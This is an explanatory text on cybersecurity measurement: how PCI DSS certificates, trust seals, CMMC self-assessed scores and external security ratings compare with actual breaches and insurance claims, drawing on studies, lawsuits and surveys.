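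By November 30 the attackers had put card-stealing software on most of Target's tills. *The Target Data Breach* (Weiss and Miller, 2014) reports that they took about 40 million card numbers and contact details for up to 70 million customers.

PCI DSS required two-factor authentication (a password plus a second proof, such as a code sent to a phone) for remote access to payment networks. A former Target manager said the company rarely required it of minor contractors. That may not have broken the rule, because Fazio probably used a billing system that was not technically related to the tills. It is unclear how the attackers got from the billing system to the tills, but they may have used a default account in management software. If so, that step was closer to what the standard covers, since PCI DSS requires companies to change default passwords.

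Starting on November 30, Target's FireEye detection system issued an urgent alert each time the attackers installed software for sending out the stolen data. The security team did not react, and it had not allowed FireEye to delete such software automatically. Target learned of the breach from the Department of Justice on December 12. An assessor visiting in September could have confirmed that Target had a detection system, but not that the security team would respond to its alerts in November.

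### Whether any compliant company has been breached

The card industry has long replied that no breached company has been found fully compliant at the time of its breach. On this view, Heartland and Target had certificates but were not following the standard when they were breached, so their breaches do not count against it.

Herley treated a breach at a company that had passed this audit as proof that passing is not sufficient for security. The industry avoids that conclusion by reassessing the company after the breach and declaring it noncompliant, which makes the standard hard to refute. The second assessor knows that something went wrong and can search 851 controls for a lapse. Suppose a company has a 99.9% chance of meeting each control, independently of the others. Its chance of meeting all of them is 0.999 to the power 851, or about 43%. More than half of such companies would therefore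 fail a perfectly thorough inspection, whether or not anyone had attacked them. Finding a lapse at a breached company means little unless similar companies that were not breached do better under the same scrutiny.

Compliance can lapse after an audit, as the industry says. Stevens and colleagues cite evidence that many organisations tidy up their security before an audit and then neglect it until the next one. A PCI assessor told them that companies often delay repairs, then assign one or two people to work full time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. Target could have complied in September and not in November. But a customer or business partner sees only the certificate, and if compliance can lapse within weeks, a yearly audit cannot show that a company stayed compliant between audits.

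Heartland's flawed form was there throughout several assessments, so a lapse in compliance between assessments does not explain it. Either the form broke the rules and the assessors repeatedly certified a company that did not comply, or the rules did not cover it and a compliant company was open to a breach. In both cases, the certificate did not show that Heartland was safe from a common attack.

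### A test shop with planted flaws

Rahaman and colleagues tested the scanning firms. They built an online shop, BuggyCart, from software that real merchants use and planted 35 flaws in it. A scanner could in principle detect 29 of these from outside, and the rules required merchants to fix 26 of the 29. The researchers then ordered scans from six services, four of which the council had approved. They fixed only what each service demanded and had it rescan the shop until the shop passed.

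All six services certified the shop while it still had serious flaws:

| Service | Price | Approved by the council | Flaws found, of 29 | Flaws left when certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 1 | $2,995 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 2 | $2,190 a year | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | $67 a month | No | 7 | 25 |
| Scanner 4 | $495 a year | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 5 | $250 a year | Yes | 16 | 15 |
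| Scanner 6 | $59 a quarter | No | 16 | 20 |

Scanners 1 and 4 produced the same results because they ran on the same equipment, although one cost six times as much as the other. Scanner 2 was the strictest, but it left seven flaws, all of which the rules required merchants to fix. Two of those were SQL injection flaws in the login pages, each with a CVSS score of 9.8. None of the six services found either one, although the same type of flaw had let intruders into Heartland a decade earlier.

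The services missed some hidden flaws even though they searched for them, sending the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. Four general-purpose website scanners did little better. One found one of the two SQL injection flaws, and the other three found neither. Five of the six services also broke the guidelines by certifying the shop despite faults they had found. Every service found that the shop's database was open to the internet, which the guidelines treat as an automatic failure, but only Scanners 2 and 5 insisted on a fix.

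Merchants choose and pay their scanning firm, so a strict firm may lose customers to a more lenient one. The council has some power to counter this pressure, since it tests firms before approving them and warns or removes them after complaints. It also shared the study with the companies that run its test sites.

The researchers then examined 1,203 real websites that take card payments, using 17 checks that would not disrupt a working site. They found at least one flaw that should have prevented certification on 86% of the sites, and two or more on 43%. The most common flaw, on 63% of sites, was a missing integrity check on scripts loaded from elsewhere, which leaves a site unable to detect tampering with those scripts. The researchers rated this flaw as medium in severity, and an attacker still has to get a malicious script into place, so the 86% does not mean that criminals could easily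 steal from most of these sites. The researchers also did not see the sites' certificates, and assumed that the sites had passed their scans because banks require it.

The 86% figure does provide the comparison missing from the industry's reply. If a few gentle checks can find a disqualifying flaw at most shops that are operating normally, an investigator will usually find one at a breached shop too, so finding one does not show that non-compliance caused the breach.

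### Flaws that remain under perfect compliance

Better scanning would not fix any gaps in the rules themselves. Stevens and colleagues looked for such gaps by assuming an organisation follows a standard to the letter and asking what could still go wrong. At least three researchers read each of three US standards line by line: PCI DSS, the IRS's rules for protecting federal tax information, and one of the security standards for the electricity grid. They kept a problem only if everyone who had read that standard agreed on it.

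They found 148 problems, 46 of them in PCI DSS. They rated eight of those as high risk, 22 as moderate and 16 as low. Most involved processes that the standard described in too little detail. For example, PCI DSS required companies to correct weaknesses found in penetration tests but did not set a deadline or specify who was responsible.

The standard's safeguards applied only to the segment of the network that held card data, a gap that matches how attackers got into Heartland and Target. A company could pass with no security controls anywhere else, so an attacker could break into a weaker area and try to reach the card data from there. The researchers rated this a moderate risk because the attack requires several weaknesses at once. They later learned that the group drafting version 4 had changed the section to cover the whole network.

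Some rules could make security worse. PCI DSS prescribed extra audit checks for companies that used automated monitoring to look for unauthorised wireless devices. A company without such monitoring avoided those checks and the risk of failing them. The tax rules still required users to change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down.

Four outside experts reviewed 49 of the problems. They confirmed 36 from experience, called 10 plausible and rejected three. A single expert, from an organisation belonging to the PCI council, reviewed 20 of the PCI DSS problems, confirming 18 and calling two plausible. The experts often pointed out that organisations have defences beyond what the standard requires. They also thought the problems with the tax and electricity standards were less likely to occur than the researchers did. The study therefore identifies ways a compliant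 company could be breached, but it can't show how often attackers use them. It assumes that companies follow the standards literally, which is realistic because all four experts had seen auditors use them as line-by-line checklists.

### Trust seals and adverse selection

A certificate with sensible rules can still mislead if the wrong organisations apply for it. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) studied the privacy seals that websites displayed to reassure visitors. The best-known seal came from TRUSTe, which was paid by the sites it approved.

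Edelman compared TRUSTe's list of members with data from SiteAdvisor, a company that tested websites automatically. SiteAdvisor gave each site's sign-up form a unique email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on isolated virtual computers to check for spyware. Of the 924 popular sites with a TRUSTe seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 13,148 (2.5%) of the 528,457 popular sites without one.

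The explanation is adverse selection, which occurs when an offer attracts the people or companies that make it a bad deal for the other side. Annuities, which pay an income for life, appeal most to people who expect to live long, so the insurer pays for longer than it would for average customers. A seal likewise appeals most to a site that visitors would otherwise distrust. Such a site can buy credibility by paying the fee, unless the certifier checks applicants carefully enough to reject it.

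Edelman derived a simple condition from this. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In the TRUSTe data, 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) had the seal, compared with 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy sites (0.38%), so untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to have it. The pattern held when Edelman adjusted for popularity and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

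TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that every certified site had to make changes first. Both claims are compatible with the study's result, since a bad site may improve and still be worse than average. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things that TRUSTe's rules did not forbid, such as sending large amounts of email. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, answered that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct.

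BBBOnLine, a rival seal with more thorough checks, did not show the same effect. Three of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy, but with so few sites, the advantage over uncertified ones could be due to chance. The scheme had a backlog of applications, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

Unlike these seals, PCI DSS is mandatory for companies that take cards, so having a certificate is not a sign that a merchant is dubious. But merchants can choose their scanning firm, and those with the most to hide have the strongest reason to pick a lenient one. Customers cannot tell from the certificate how strict the firm was.

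Many business customers ask software suppliers for similar proof, such as a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion of a company's security controls. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve, a start-up founded in 2023, promised to use AI agents to cut preparation from months to days and claimed more than 1,000 customers in January 2026. Later that year, a writer using the name DeepDelver accused Delve of deceiving customers with fake compliance, including fabricated evidence. AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception* reports Delve's reply that independent, accredited firms carried out the audits and that Delve, like its competitors, supplied only draft templates.

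The accusations remain unproven. Delve's reply leaves open how closely the auditors examined what the templates produced. Customers could choose their own auditor or take one from Delve's network. An auditor who depends on such referrals has the same reason to be lenient as a scanning firm that depends on merchants' fees.

### Evidence that compliance helps

The test shop also provides evidence that compliance helps. It began with 29 detectable flaws, and the researchers had to remove 22 of them to pass Scanner 2 and between 11 and 14 to pass the other approved services. A merchant who would otherwise have done nothing would be safer after passing any of these scans, even though the certificate overstates the shop's security.

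The survey of real shops is consistent with this. Three of the planted flaws were gone from the test shop by the time any service certified it: a default database password, web folders open to browsing, and the TRACE command. The researchers found neither of the first two at any of the 1,203 real shops, and found the third at 4%. Another four flaws, which at most one service made the researchers fix, were present at 3%, 14%, 21% and 63% of shops. Merchants seem to fix what scanners require, but there are other possible explanations. Software makers may have changed their default settings, and the gentle checks may have missed some open folders. The researchers could also test for a default password only at the 59 shops whose databases were reachable from the internet.

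A company can remove flaws and still be breached, and none of these studies compared breach rates at compliant and non-compliant companies. The standard is compulsory, so there is no obvious group of similar companies outside it to compare them with. Researchers could instead compare later card thefts at merchants whose scanning firms differ in strictness. Much of the data already exists, since banks collect the compliance reports and card brands monitor for stolen cards.

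## Self-assessed maturity scores in US defence contracting

The US Defense Department has relied on contractors to vouch for their own security in protecting military information, much as most small merchants vouch for their card security in a questionnaire. Since 2017 its contractors have had to follow NIST Special Publication 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements for companies that hold controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is sensitive but not classified. According to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, the government largely let contractors report their own compliance for eight years. They now report it as a score with a maximum of 110. Scores can be negative, and one company reported a score that was 246 points too high.

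The department's remedy was the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), whose name comes from an older way of grading organisations.

### What a maturity model grades

A maturity model grades how settled and repeatable an organisation's processes are, usually in levels. In security patching, for example, a company is at the lowest level if someone patches a server when they remember to. At higher levels, the company has a written procedure, follows it in every department and records how long each patch takes. At the top level, it uses those records to improve the procedure.

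Maturity scoring became popular through the Capability Maturity Model for software. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute began work on the model in 1986, because the US government wanted a way to judge software contractors. Its five levels were initial, repeatable, defined, managed and optimising. The reasoning was that a team with a stable process is more likely to deliver on time again than a team that relied on heroic effort.

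Security models adopted the levels. Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of US federal agencies, grade their agencies' security programmes on a five-level scale that starts at "Ad-Hoc". CISA's *FY 2025 IG FISMA Metrics Evaluation Guide* (2025) suggests penetration tests and simulated attacks as additional evidence for some metrics, but the levels describe processes, so the scale is an attribute-based measure.

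Models of this kind prescribe what an organisation should do to reach each level. The Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), first published in 2009, instead describes what firms already do. Its creators catalogued the activities that nine companies used to secure the software they wrote, and later editions added many more companies. A firm can use BSIMM to see which common activities it lacks. But an activity can be common without being effective, just as a company can consistently follow a bad patching procedure.

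The defence score is a maturity score only in a loose sense, because it records whether a contractor meets each requirement, not how well established the underlying process is. The first version of CMMC graded processes on five levels. The current version has three levels and no longer grades processes separately.

### Computing a contractor's score

A contractor starts with 110 points and loses 5, 3 or 1 for each requirement it does not meet, depending on the likely harm (DoD, 2020). The deduction is 5 points if the gap could let attackers break into the network or steal controlled unclassified information (CUI) on a significant scale, 3 if the effect would be specific and confined, and 1 if it would be limited or indirect.

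Forty-four requirements carry a deduction of up to 5 points, 14 carry a deduction of 3 points and 51 carry a deduction of 1 point. The remaining requirement, a written security plan for the system, has no point value because assessors cannot score a system without one. A contractor that met none of the scored requirements would lose 44 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 51 × 1 = 313 points and score 110 − 313 = −203, the minimum.

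Suppose a small machine shop makes parts from military drawings and has five gaps:

| Gap | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Staff log in with only a password | 5 |
| Nobody scans the systems for known flaws | 5 |
| Laptops hold unencrypted CUI | 3 |
| Idle screens do not lock | 1 |
| Nobody has tested the plan for responding to an attack | 1 |

The shop loses 15 points and scores 95. A second shop has no antivirus software, does not install security patches and keeps accounts open after employees leave. It loses 5 points for each gap, so it also scores 95. A third shop scores 95 with 15 one-point gaps, such as missing warning notices on login screens, unmarked storage media and reused passwords. More than six trillion different sets of gaps add up to 15 points.

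The government sees little of this variety. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) requires contractors to submit a summary score, such as 95 out of 110. The submission identifies the system and the date of the assessment but does not list the gaps.

As with the old CVSS formula, the result depends on the numbers chosen for each answer. If each of the most serious gaps took off 10 points instead of 5, the first shop would score 85, the second 80 and the third still 95.

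eCFR's *CMMC Scoring Methodology* allows partial credit for incomplete work only in limited cases, such as multi-factor authentication. A company that uses it for remote and administrator logins, but not for ordinary ones, loses 3 points instead of 5.

DoD gives a self-assessed score a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generated it. Yet a company must submit a score before it can win most defence contracts, and a low-confidence score has been enough to meet that requirement.

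### What outsiders found

In January 2021 MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, reported a score of 104, which implied only a few gaps. According to the Justice Department, a cybersecurity consultant told the company in July 2022 that its score was really −142, having found 78% of the requirements unimplemented. The company is unlikely to have dismantled most of its defences in the 18 months between the two scores.

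MORSECORP had hired the consultant itself, and The Record reports that the company waited nearly a year to correct its score, until after investigators had issued a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle the government's case under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies that deceive the government to obtain money. The law firm Foley (2025) points out that the settlement does not indicate any breach; a false score was enough for a penalty.

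In December 2020 Georgia Tech reported a score of 98 for its whole campus. In its lawsuit, the Justice Department alleged that the university had no campus-wide IT system, and that the score was for a "fictitious" environment in which no defence work could take place. If so, the Pentagon could have learned nothing from the score about the laboratory doing its research, even if the score was calculated correctly.

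The Justice Department alleged that the laboratory, which carried out sensitive cyber-defence research, had failed to install, update or run antivirus tools until December 2021 and had lacked a security plan until at least February 2020. Two whistleblowers had started the case in 2022. Georgia Tech's research arm settled in 2025 for $875,000 without admitting liability. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Tech settles federal lawsuit after alleged cybersecurity violations* (2025) quotes the university's statement that it had denied the allegations from the outset.

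Lawsuits cannot show how common inflated scores are, because each one starts with a complaint. Broader checks suggest that full compliance was rare. Cybersecurity Ventures' *Reality Check* describes outside assessments from 2019 in which no company met every requirement and the average company had implemented 39% of them. These contractors knew about the rules and wanted to comply, so the average across the industry may have been lower.

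In 2022 the US Department of Defense's Inspector General audited ten research contractors and found that all of them had violated security requirements. Five had no automated controls on removable storage such as USB sticks, and one had no plan for responding to an attack. The auditors blamed the department's contracting officers, who had not verified whether contractors complied. The audit tested security controls, not reported scores, so it does not show how much contractors overstate their scores on average.

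Self-assessed scores have since risen. Cybersecurity Dive reports that in surveys by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, the mean score was −25 in 2022, −12 in 2024, +33 in 2025 and +51 in 2026. Over the last three surveys, the share of contractors reporting high confidence fell from 94% to 89% and then 65%, and in 2026 only 1% said they were fully ready for a CMMC assessment. Contractors may have improved their security while also learning how much proof an assessor would demand. The surveys can't distinguish real improvement from more generous scoring, but serious gaps remain, since only 63% of contractors said they had adopted multi-factor authentication.

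### Outside assessment and its suspension

CMMC added almost no new security requirements for most contractors. Its purpose was to make them prove that they met the existing ones. It has three levels:

- **Level 1** covers basic precautions for companies that handle routine contract information but no CUI. They assess themselves.
- **Level 2** covers the 110 requirements, for companies that handle CUI. Some could assess themselves, but many would have needed an assessment by an accredited private firm.
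- **Level 3** adds further requirements for companies on high-priority programmes that face sophisticated attackers. Government assessors check these.

In a Level 2 outside assessment, the assessors read policies and technical records, interview employees and test selected controls. A company that scores at least 88 can receive a conditional certificate and has 180 days to close its remaining gaps. These must all be one-point gaps, with one exception for encryption, and a few one-point requirements must already be met. This rule partly corrects the weakness of the total score. Of the three shops with 95 points, the first two would fail because of their larger gaps, while the third could pass conditionally if it already met those few requirements.

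Self-assessment began in November 2025, and the second phase, outside assessment, was due to begin on November 10, 2026. On July 13, 2026, the Pentagon suspended the second phase and told its buyers to remove the requirement from open solicitations. As a result, in late 2026 the department generally does not require outside assessments. Contractors must still protect CUI and submit self-assessments, and the government checks a selected few.

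The Pentagon gave two main reasons, a shortage of assessors and the cost to small companies. In DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2*, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, says that more than 100,000 companies need assessment and that there are about 100 approved assessors. These assessors are firms. CSIS counts 92 of them in late 2025, along with 633 certified individual assessors. Certificates would generally last three years, so even if each individual worked alone, they would have had to complete about 53 assessments a year, or about one a week. GAO (2026), the US Congress's audit office, had warned in March that the department had no plan for the shortage.

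The argument about cost is weaker. The Pentagon estimated that a first outside assessment would cost a small company about $102,000, with about $31,000 going to the assessment firm and the rest to preparation, documents and staff time. It excluded the cost of meeting the requirements, on the grounds that contractors should have met them years ago. The Small Business Administration's estimates were far higher, at about $593,800 for a small company that needs an outside assessment and $388,600 for one that can assess itself, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). On those figures, about two-thirds of the expense would remain without an outside assessment.

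Contractors' accounts support this. The department asked them for comments. *CMMC Pause*, a blog post by Hive Systems, which sells CMMC services, summarises press reports on 997 of the responses. Some respondents complained about assessors' fees, but they also frequently mentioned software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and uncertainty about which information they had to protect. Contractors face all of these under self-assessment too.

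Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on October 27 that a Pentagon task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes. According to Hive Systems, the changes include more consistent guidance for assessors, clearer marking of CUI, credit for work done under other security standards and possibly a narrower restart of the second phase. At the end of October, none had been approved and there was no new deadline.

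### What checking can and cannot fix

An outside assessor can catch a company that claims 104 points but deserves −142, or one that scores a nonexistent system. Early results suggest that these assessments are somewhat rigorous. MeriTalk reports an industry survey in which 63% of contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they had passed at the first attempt. More than a third had not, although nearly all had paid for expert help to prepare.

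Contractors would choose and pay their assessment firms, as merchants do under PCI DSS, which would give the firms the same incentive to be lenient. MORSECORP also paid its consultant and still received a very poor score, but the consultant was giving private advice and the company did not need a pass to win contracts. As one safeguard under CMMC, a government team assesses the assessment firms before they can certify anyone.

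Assessors may also disagree with each other. The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms and defends CMMC's use of private assessors, wants to reduce "inconsistent conformity interpretations". If two assessors read a requirement worth five points differently, one contractor could pass and another with the same defences could fail.

Even a consistent and honest score would describe only one day in a three-year period. "Compliance doesn't equal security," says Davies, quoted in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026). Davies wants continuous checks instead of one-off ones, and objects that CMMC ignores the machinery on production lines. Because the requirements are meant to keep information secret, a supplier could meet all 110 and still be unable to deliver parts after an attack on its factory equipment.

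None of these audits, surveys or lawsuits compares scores with breaches, so they can't show whether companies with high verified scores suffer fewer breaches. The Pentagon did ask contractors about the value of self-assessment, including whether it had made their security more dynamic or served "only for compliance purposes", according to the questions reproduced by the SBA Office of Advocacy. The answers can show what contractors believe, but incident records would be better evidence.

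The Pentagon already collects much of the data needed to test whether the scores predict security incidents. It keeps contractors' scores in a database, and its standard contract terms require companies that handle CUI to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Analysts could compare incident rates at companies of similar size, doing similar work, with high and low verified scores. They would have to allow for differences in detection, because several of the 110 requirements concern logging and monitoring. A company that meets them will notice a larger share of its intrusions, and could report more incidents than a careless competitor while suffering fewer. Counting only the intrusions that outsiders discovered, as happened at Heartland and Target, would reduce this bias. Insurers can avoid it by comparing their customers' controls with the claims they pay.

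## Company security ratings checked against breaches and insurance claims

A security rating grades a company's defences from outside, using what its computer systems reveal over the internet. Bitsight gives a number on a scale starting at 250, and SecurityScorecard gives a letter from A to F. Both are attribute-based measures, like payment card certificates and defence contractors' scores, but researchers and insurers have compared these ratings, and the features behind them, with actual breaches and insurance claims. The results are the best evidence that features can predict who gets attacked.

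### Grading a company from outside

A rating firm works out which internet addresses and domain names belong to a company, then scans them and combines the findings into a grade. SecurityScorecard says it collects the vast majority of its data itself. According to JD Supra, rating firms typically collect data without the company's knowledge, and their sources include hackers' forums.

Some findings are possible ways for an intruder to get in. An open port, for example, is a numbered channel on which a computer accepts connections, and an intruder can attack the program listening there. Other findings suggest how well the company maintains its systems. An expired website certificate suggests that nobody is looking after the site, and servers often reveal their software version, which shows how quickly the company installs patches. Signs of infection are more direct evidence, because if a computer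 at one of the company's internet addresses is sending spam, an attacker has probably already taken it over.

A scan cannot show whether staff respond to alerts, which staff at Target failed to do. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024), a review of 18 studies of security controls, describes a trade-off between scans, which give good data about part of a network, and questionnaires, which cover the whole network but give poor data.

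Rated companies complained that they could not see how rating firms graded them. In Insurance Journal's *U.S. Firms Issue Principles for Cyber Risk Ratings Used by Insurers* (2017), JPMorgan's security chief, Rohan Amin, objected that the methods were proprietary and lacked transparency. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce responded to such complaints with *Principles for Fair and Accurate Security Ratings* (2017), which 42 organisations supported, including JPMorgan, Bitsight and SecurityScorecard. Under the principles, a company can see its rating and challenge errors even if it is not a customer, and commercial agreements must not directly affect a rating. Rating firms must also give notice before they change their methods. Beauchesne explained in a post for the Chamber that sudden changes can disrupt the risk models of customers who rely on the ratings.

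The principles include no penalty for breaking them. They also have no provision for comparing different firms' grades for the same company, which would test reliability. Two firms could easily disagree, because they may attribute different internet addresses to the company or weight the same expired certificate differently. The principles do address validity, because under them firms should publish evidence of how well their models have performed.

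### Predicting breaches

*Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (Liu, Sarabi and colleagues, 2015) is the best-documented test of this kind. It tried to predict security incidents from 258 features that outsiders can measure. Five features measured poor management, such as the share of a network's website certificates that browsers would not trust. Another 180 were daily counts, taken over 60 days, of how many of the network's addresses were on blacklists for spam, phishing and scanning (probing other computers for weaknesses). A further 72 summarised those counts, including how long bad spells lasted, and the last was the network's size.

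The researchers matched these features with more than 1,000 incidents from three public databases. They trained a random forest, a program that builds many decision trees from random samples of the data and combines their results into a probability. To make the test a real forecast, they trained it on earlier incidents and tested it on later ones:

| Incident database | Training period | Test period |
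|---|---|---|
| VERIS Community Database | August to December 2013 | January to December 2014 |
| Hackmageddon | October to December 2013 | January to February 2014 |
| Web Hacking Incidents Database | January to March 2014 | April to November 2014 |

With the three databases combined, the program flagged 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and 10% of those with no reported incident. On the VERIS data, it forecast incidents up to a year ahead about as well as one month ahead.

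The features that summarised blacklist activity predicted incidents better than any other group on its own. Among these, the length and frequency of periods of high blacklist activity mattered more than the number of blacklisted addresses, so how quickly an organisation cleans up infected machines seems to be a useful sign of its risk. The five management features were the weakest group on their own but improved predictions a lot when combined with the others.

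The US National Science Foundation and Department of Homeland Security supported the work. Two of the seven authors were affiliated with the company QuadMetrics, and the paper proposes commercial uses in vetting suppliers and setting insurance terms.

The 90% figure probably overstates how well the method would separate similar companies. The researchers drew their comparison group at random from about 2.9 million network owners. It is easier to tell a large retailer from a random network owner than from another large retailer. When an outside hosting company ran a victim's website, the researchers sometimes had to use the host's whole network in place of the victim's. For example, an attack on the website of Mansfield, Ohio, counted as an incident at the hosting company Linode. Most of the incidents were attacks on websites, which may be why untrusted website certificates were the most informative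 of the management features.

### What a warning means when breaches are rare

Suppose that 1 company in 100 suffers a breach in a year and that the program performs as well as it did in the test. Of 10,000 companies, 100 would suffer a breach. The program would flag 90 of them and 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 8% of the 1,080 flagged companies would suffer a breach. At a stricter setting, which caught 88% of victims and wrongly flagged 4% of other companies in the test, the share would rise to 18%.

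A warning that is wrong 92% of the time can still be useful. Only 10 of the 8,920 unflagged companies, or 0.11%, will suffer a breach, so a flagged company is about 74 times as likely to suffer one as an unflagged company. An insurer that turned away every flagged company would lose 11% of its applicants and avoid 90% of the breaches. But a buyer who dropped a single flagged supplier would probably be dropping one that would not have suffered a breach that year.

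The paper also reports an overall accuracy of 90%, but this figure is not very informative. Liu and colleagues point out that a program that labelled every organisation safe would be more than 99% accurate on their data, yet would miss every victim.

### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are in some ways a better test of security ratings than public breach reports, because many companies don't disclose breaches publicly, but policyholders have a financial reason to tell their insurers. A 2026 report by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, cites a global study in which 92% of the potential losses that policyholders reported were covered.

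Marsh McLennan's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that had not, and found 14 Bitsight measures that correlated with incidents. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* describes a study in which Bitsight and Marsh, an insurance broker owned by Marsh McLennan, analysed claims from November 2018 to June 2021. Bitsight's overall score was the strongest predictor, followed by patching speed. Patching speed also came second in a similar study by SecurityScorecard and Marsh. The agreement is encouraging, but both rating firms helped evaluate their own products.

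Marsh McLennan's 2023 study *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* examined individual controls instead of ratings. The company used its own data and planned to include the results in its model of clients' losses. It matched clients' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and reports of possible claims from the year ending in November 2021. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it, so a ratio of 2 means companies without the control had incidents twice as often.

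| Control | Ratio | Companies that had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings across systems ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Central management of administrator rights on staff computers | 2.92 | 35% |
| Target of patching high-severity flaws within 7 days | 2.19 | 24% |
| Phishing tests for staff at least once a year | 1.76 | 89% |
| Target of patching critical flaws within 7 days | 1.57 | 53% |

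The result for hardening depends on the 4% of companies that lacked it. Across all industries, 9.6% of organisations had an incident. If that rate applies to the companies that answered the hardening question, about 8% of those with hardening had an incident, compared with 45% of those without. In a sample of 1,000 companies, only 40 would lack hardening, and 18 of those would have had an incident. Marsh McLennan does not say how many companies it studied, so readers cannot judge how much of the gap could be due to chance.

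Companies that required multi-factor authentication for remote logins had fewer incidents than those that did not (a ratio of 1.25), but companies that required it for administrators had slightly more (0.85). The ratio was 1.44 for companies that required it for both groups of logins and for access to their most sensitive data. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* also cites a Microsoft study of its own product, in which multi-factor authentication cut the risk to individual accounts by 99%. These results could both be right, because an attacker who finds one account without the control can get into the company, however well it protects the others.

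A follow-up, Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), reports that organisations are 13% less likely to have a material incident if they regularly rehearse their response to a breach. This is a ratio of about 1.15, much smaller than those in the table.

### Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government-backed certificate for organisations that have five basic types of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt security updates, limits on user access and protection against malware. For the standard certificate, an organisation fills in a self-assessment, which a certification body reviews. The higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

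*Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology department (DSIT) commissioned from Pye Tait Consulting, repeats an official estimate, based on claims from 2022, that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified organisations with the same insurance policy. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a later post by Anne W for the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), put the reduction at 92%. If the two groups were otherwise alike, certified organisations would make eight claims for every 100 made by the same number of uncertified ones.

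The department and the NCSC run the scheme together, and the 92% figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. Neither publication gives the number of claims behind its percentage. IASME's *Cyber Liability Insurance* says the free cover is for UK organisations with a turnover under £20 million and pays at most £25,000, so the figures describe smaller organisations.

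The free insurance may distort the comparison. Certified organisations received it at no extra cost, while uncertified ones presumably had to buy it. Those most worried about an attack had the strongest reason to buy. Some certified organisations also had larger policies elsewhere and might have claimed on those instead.

The evaluation also cites a finding that the five controls mitigate 99% of vulnerabilities exposed to the internet. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* explains that the researchers applied randomly chosen flaws to four imaginary companies and assumed that the companies installed patches on time. In practice, companies often patch late, and attackers choose the flaws that suit them. The insurance claims figures are better evidence, despite their problems, because they come from real attacks.

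### Careful companies and useful controls

Companies choose which controls to adopt, and a careful company is likely to adopt more of them and to reduce its risk in other ways. This selection effect can make even a useless control look effective.

A useless security control can appear to prevent breaches if careful companies are more likely to buy it. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 500 are careful and each have a 2% chance of a breach in a year, while 500 are careless and each have a 10% chance. If 90% of the careful companies and 30% of the careless ones buy a control that does nothing, the 600 buyers can expect 9 + 15 = 24 breaches, a rate of 4%. The other 400 companies can expect 1 + 35 = 36 breaches, a rate of 9%. Marsh McLennan's method would give the control a ratio of 2.25, slightly higher than the real ratio for patching high-severity flaws within a week.

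The patching figures may reflect such an effect. Patching critical flaws quickly should prevent more harm than patching less severe ones quickly, yet it had the lower ratio, 1.57 against 2.19. One explanation is that many ordinary companies hurry to fix critical flaws, while only unusually diligent ones fix less severe flaws as quickly. Quick patching of less severe flaws would then be a better sign of diligence, even if it prevented fewer attacks.

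DSIT's evaluators acknowledged the problem. Most holders of Cyber Essentials thought they would have adopted the controls anyway, and 76% had taken further precautions. But 35% first got certified mainly because government contracts required it, the most common main reason, so not all holders were motivated by caution.

A compulsory scheme is a better test because careless companies have to take part too. The wealth manager St. James's Place requires the firms in its network to hold Cyber Essentials Plus. In IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*, the company reports that security incidents fell by about 80%. This is evidence that the controls themselves help, although the company was judging its own policy and other changes may have contributed. IASME also runs the scheme for the NCSC.

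Selection can also make good controls look harmful. A bank attracts more attackers than a bakery, so it spends more on security and may still suffer more breaches. *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021), a review of research on cyber risk, found that simple statistics had linked higher security spending, and even installing updates, with more compromises. The review explains outcomes by the threat a company faces, its exposure (how much it has that could be attacked) and its security. Once studies allowed for threat and exposure, security helped explain who was compromised, especially when the studies combined several security indicators.

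This supports combining many features, as Liu and colleagues and the rating firms do. It also weakens Marsh McLennan's ranking of controls, which was based on testing each control separately, without adjusting for threat or exposure. Woods and Böhme concluded that the evidence available in 2021 could not show which security measures reduce harm.

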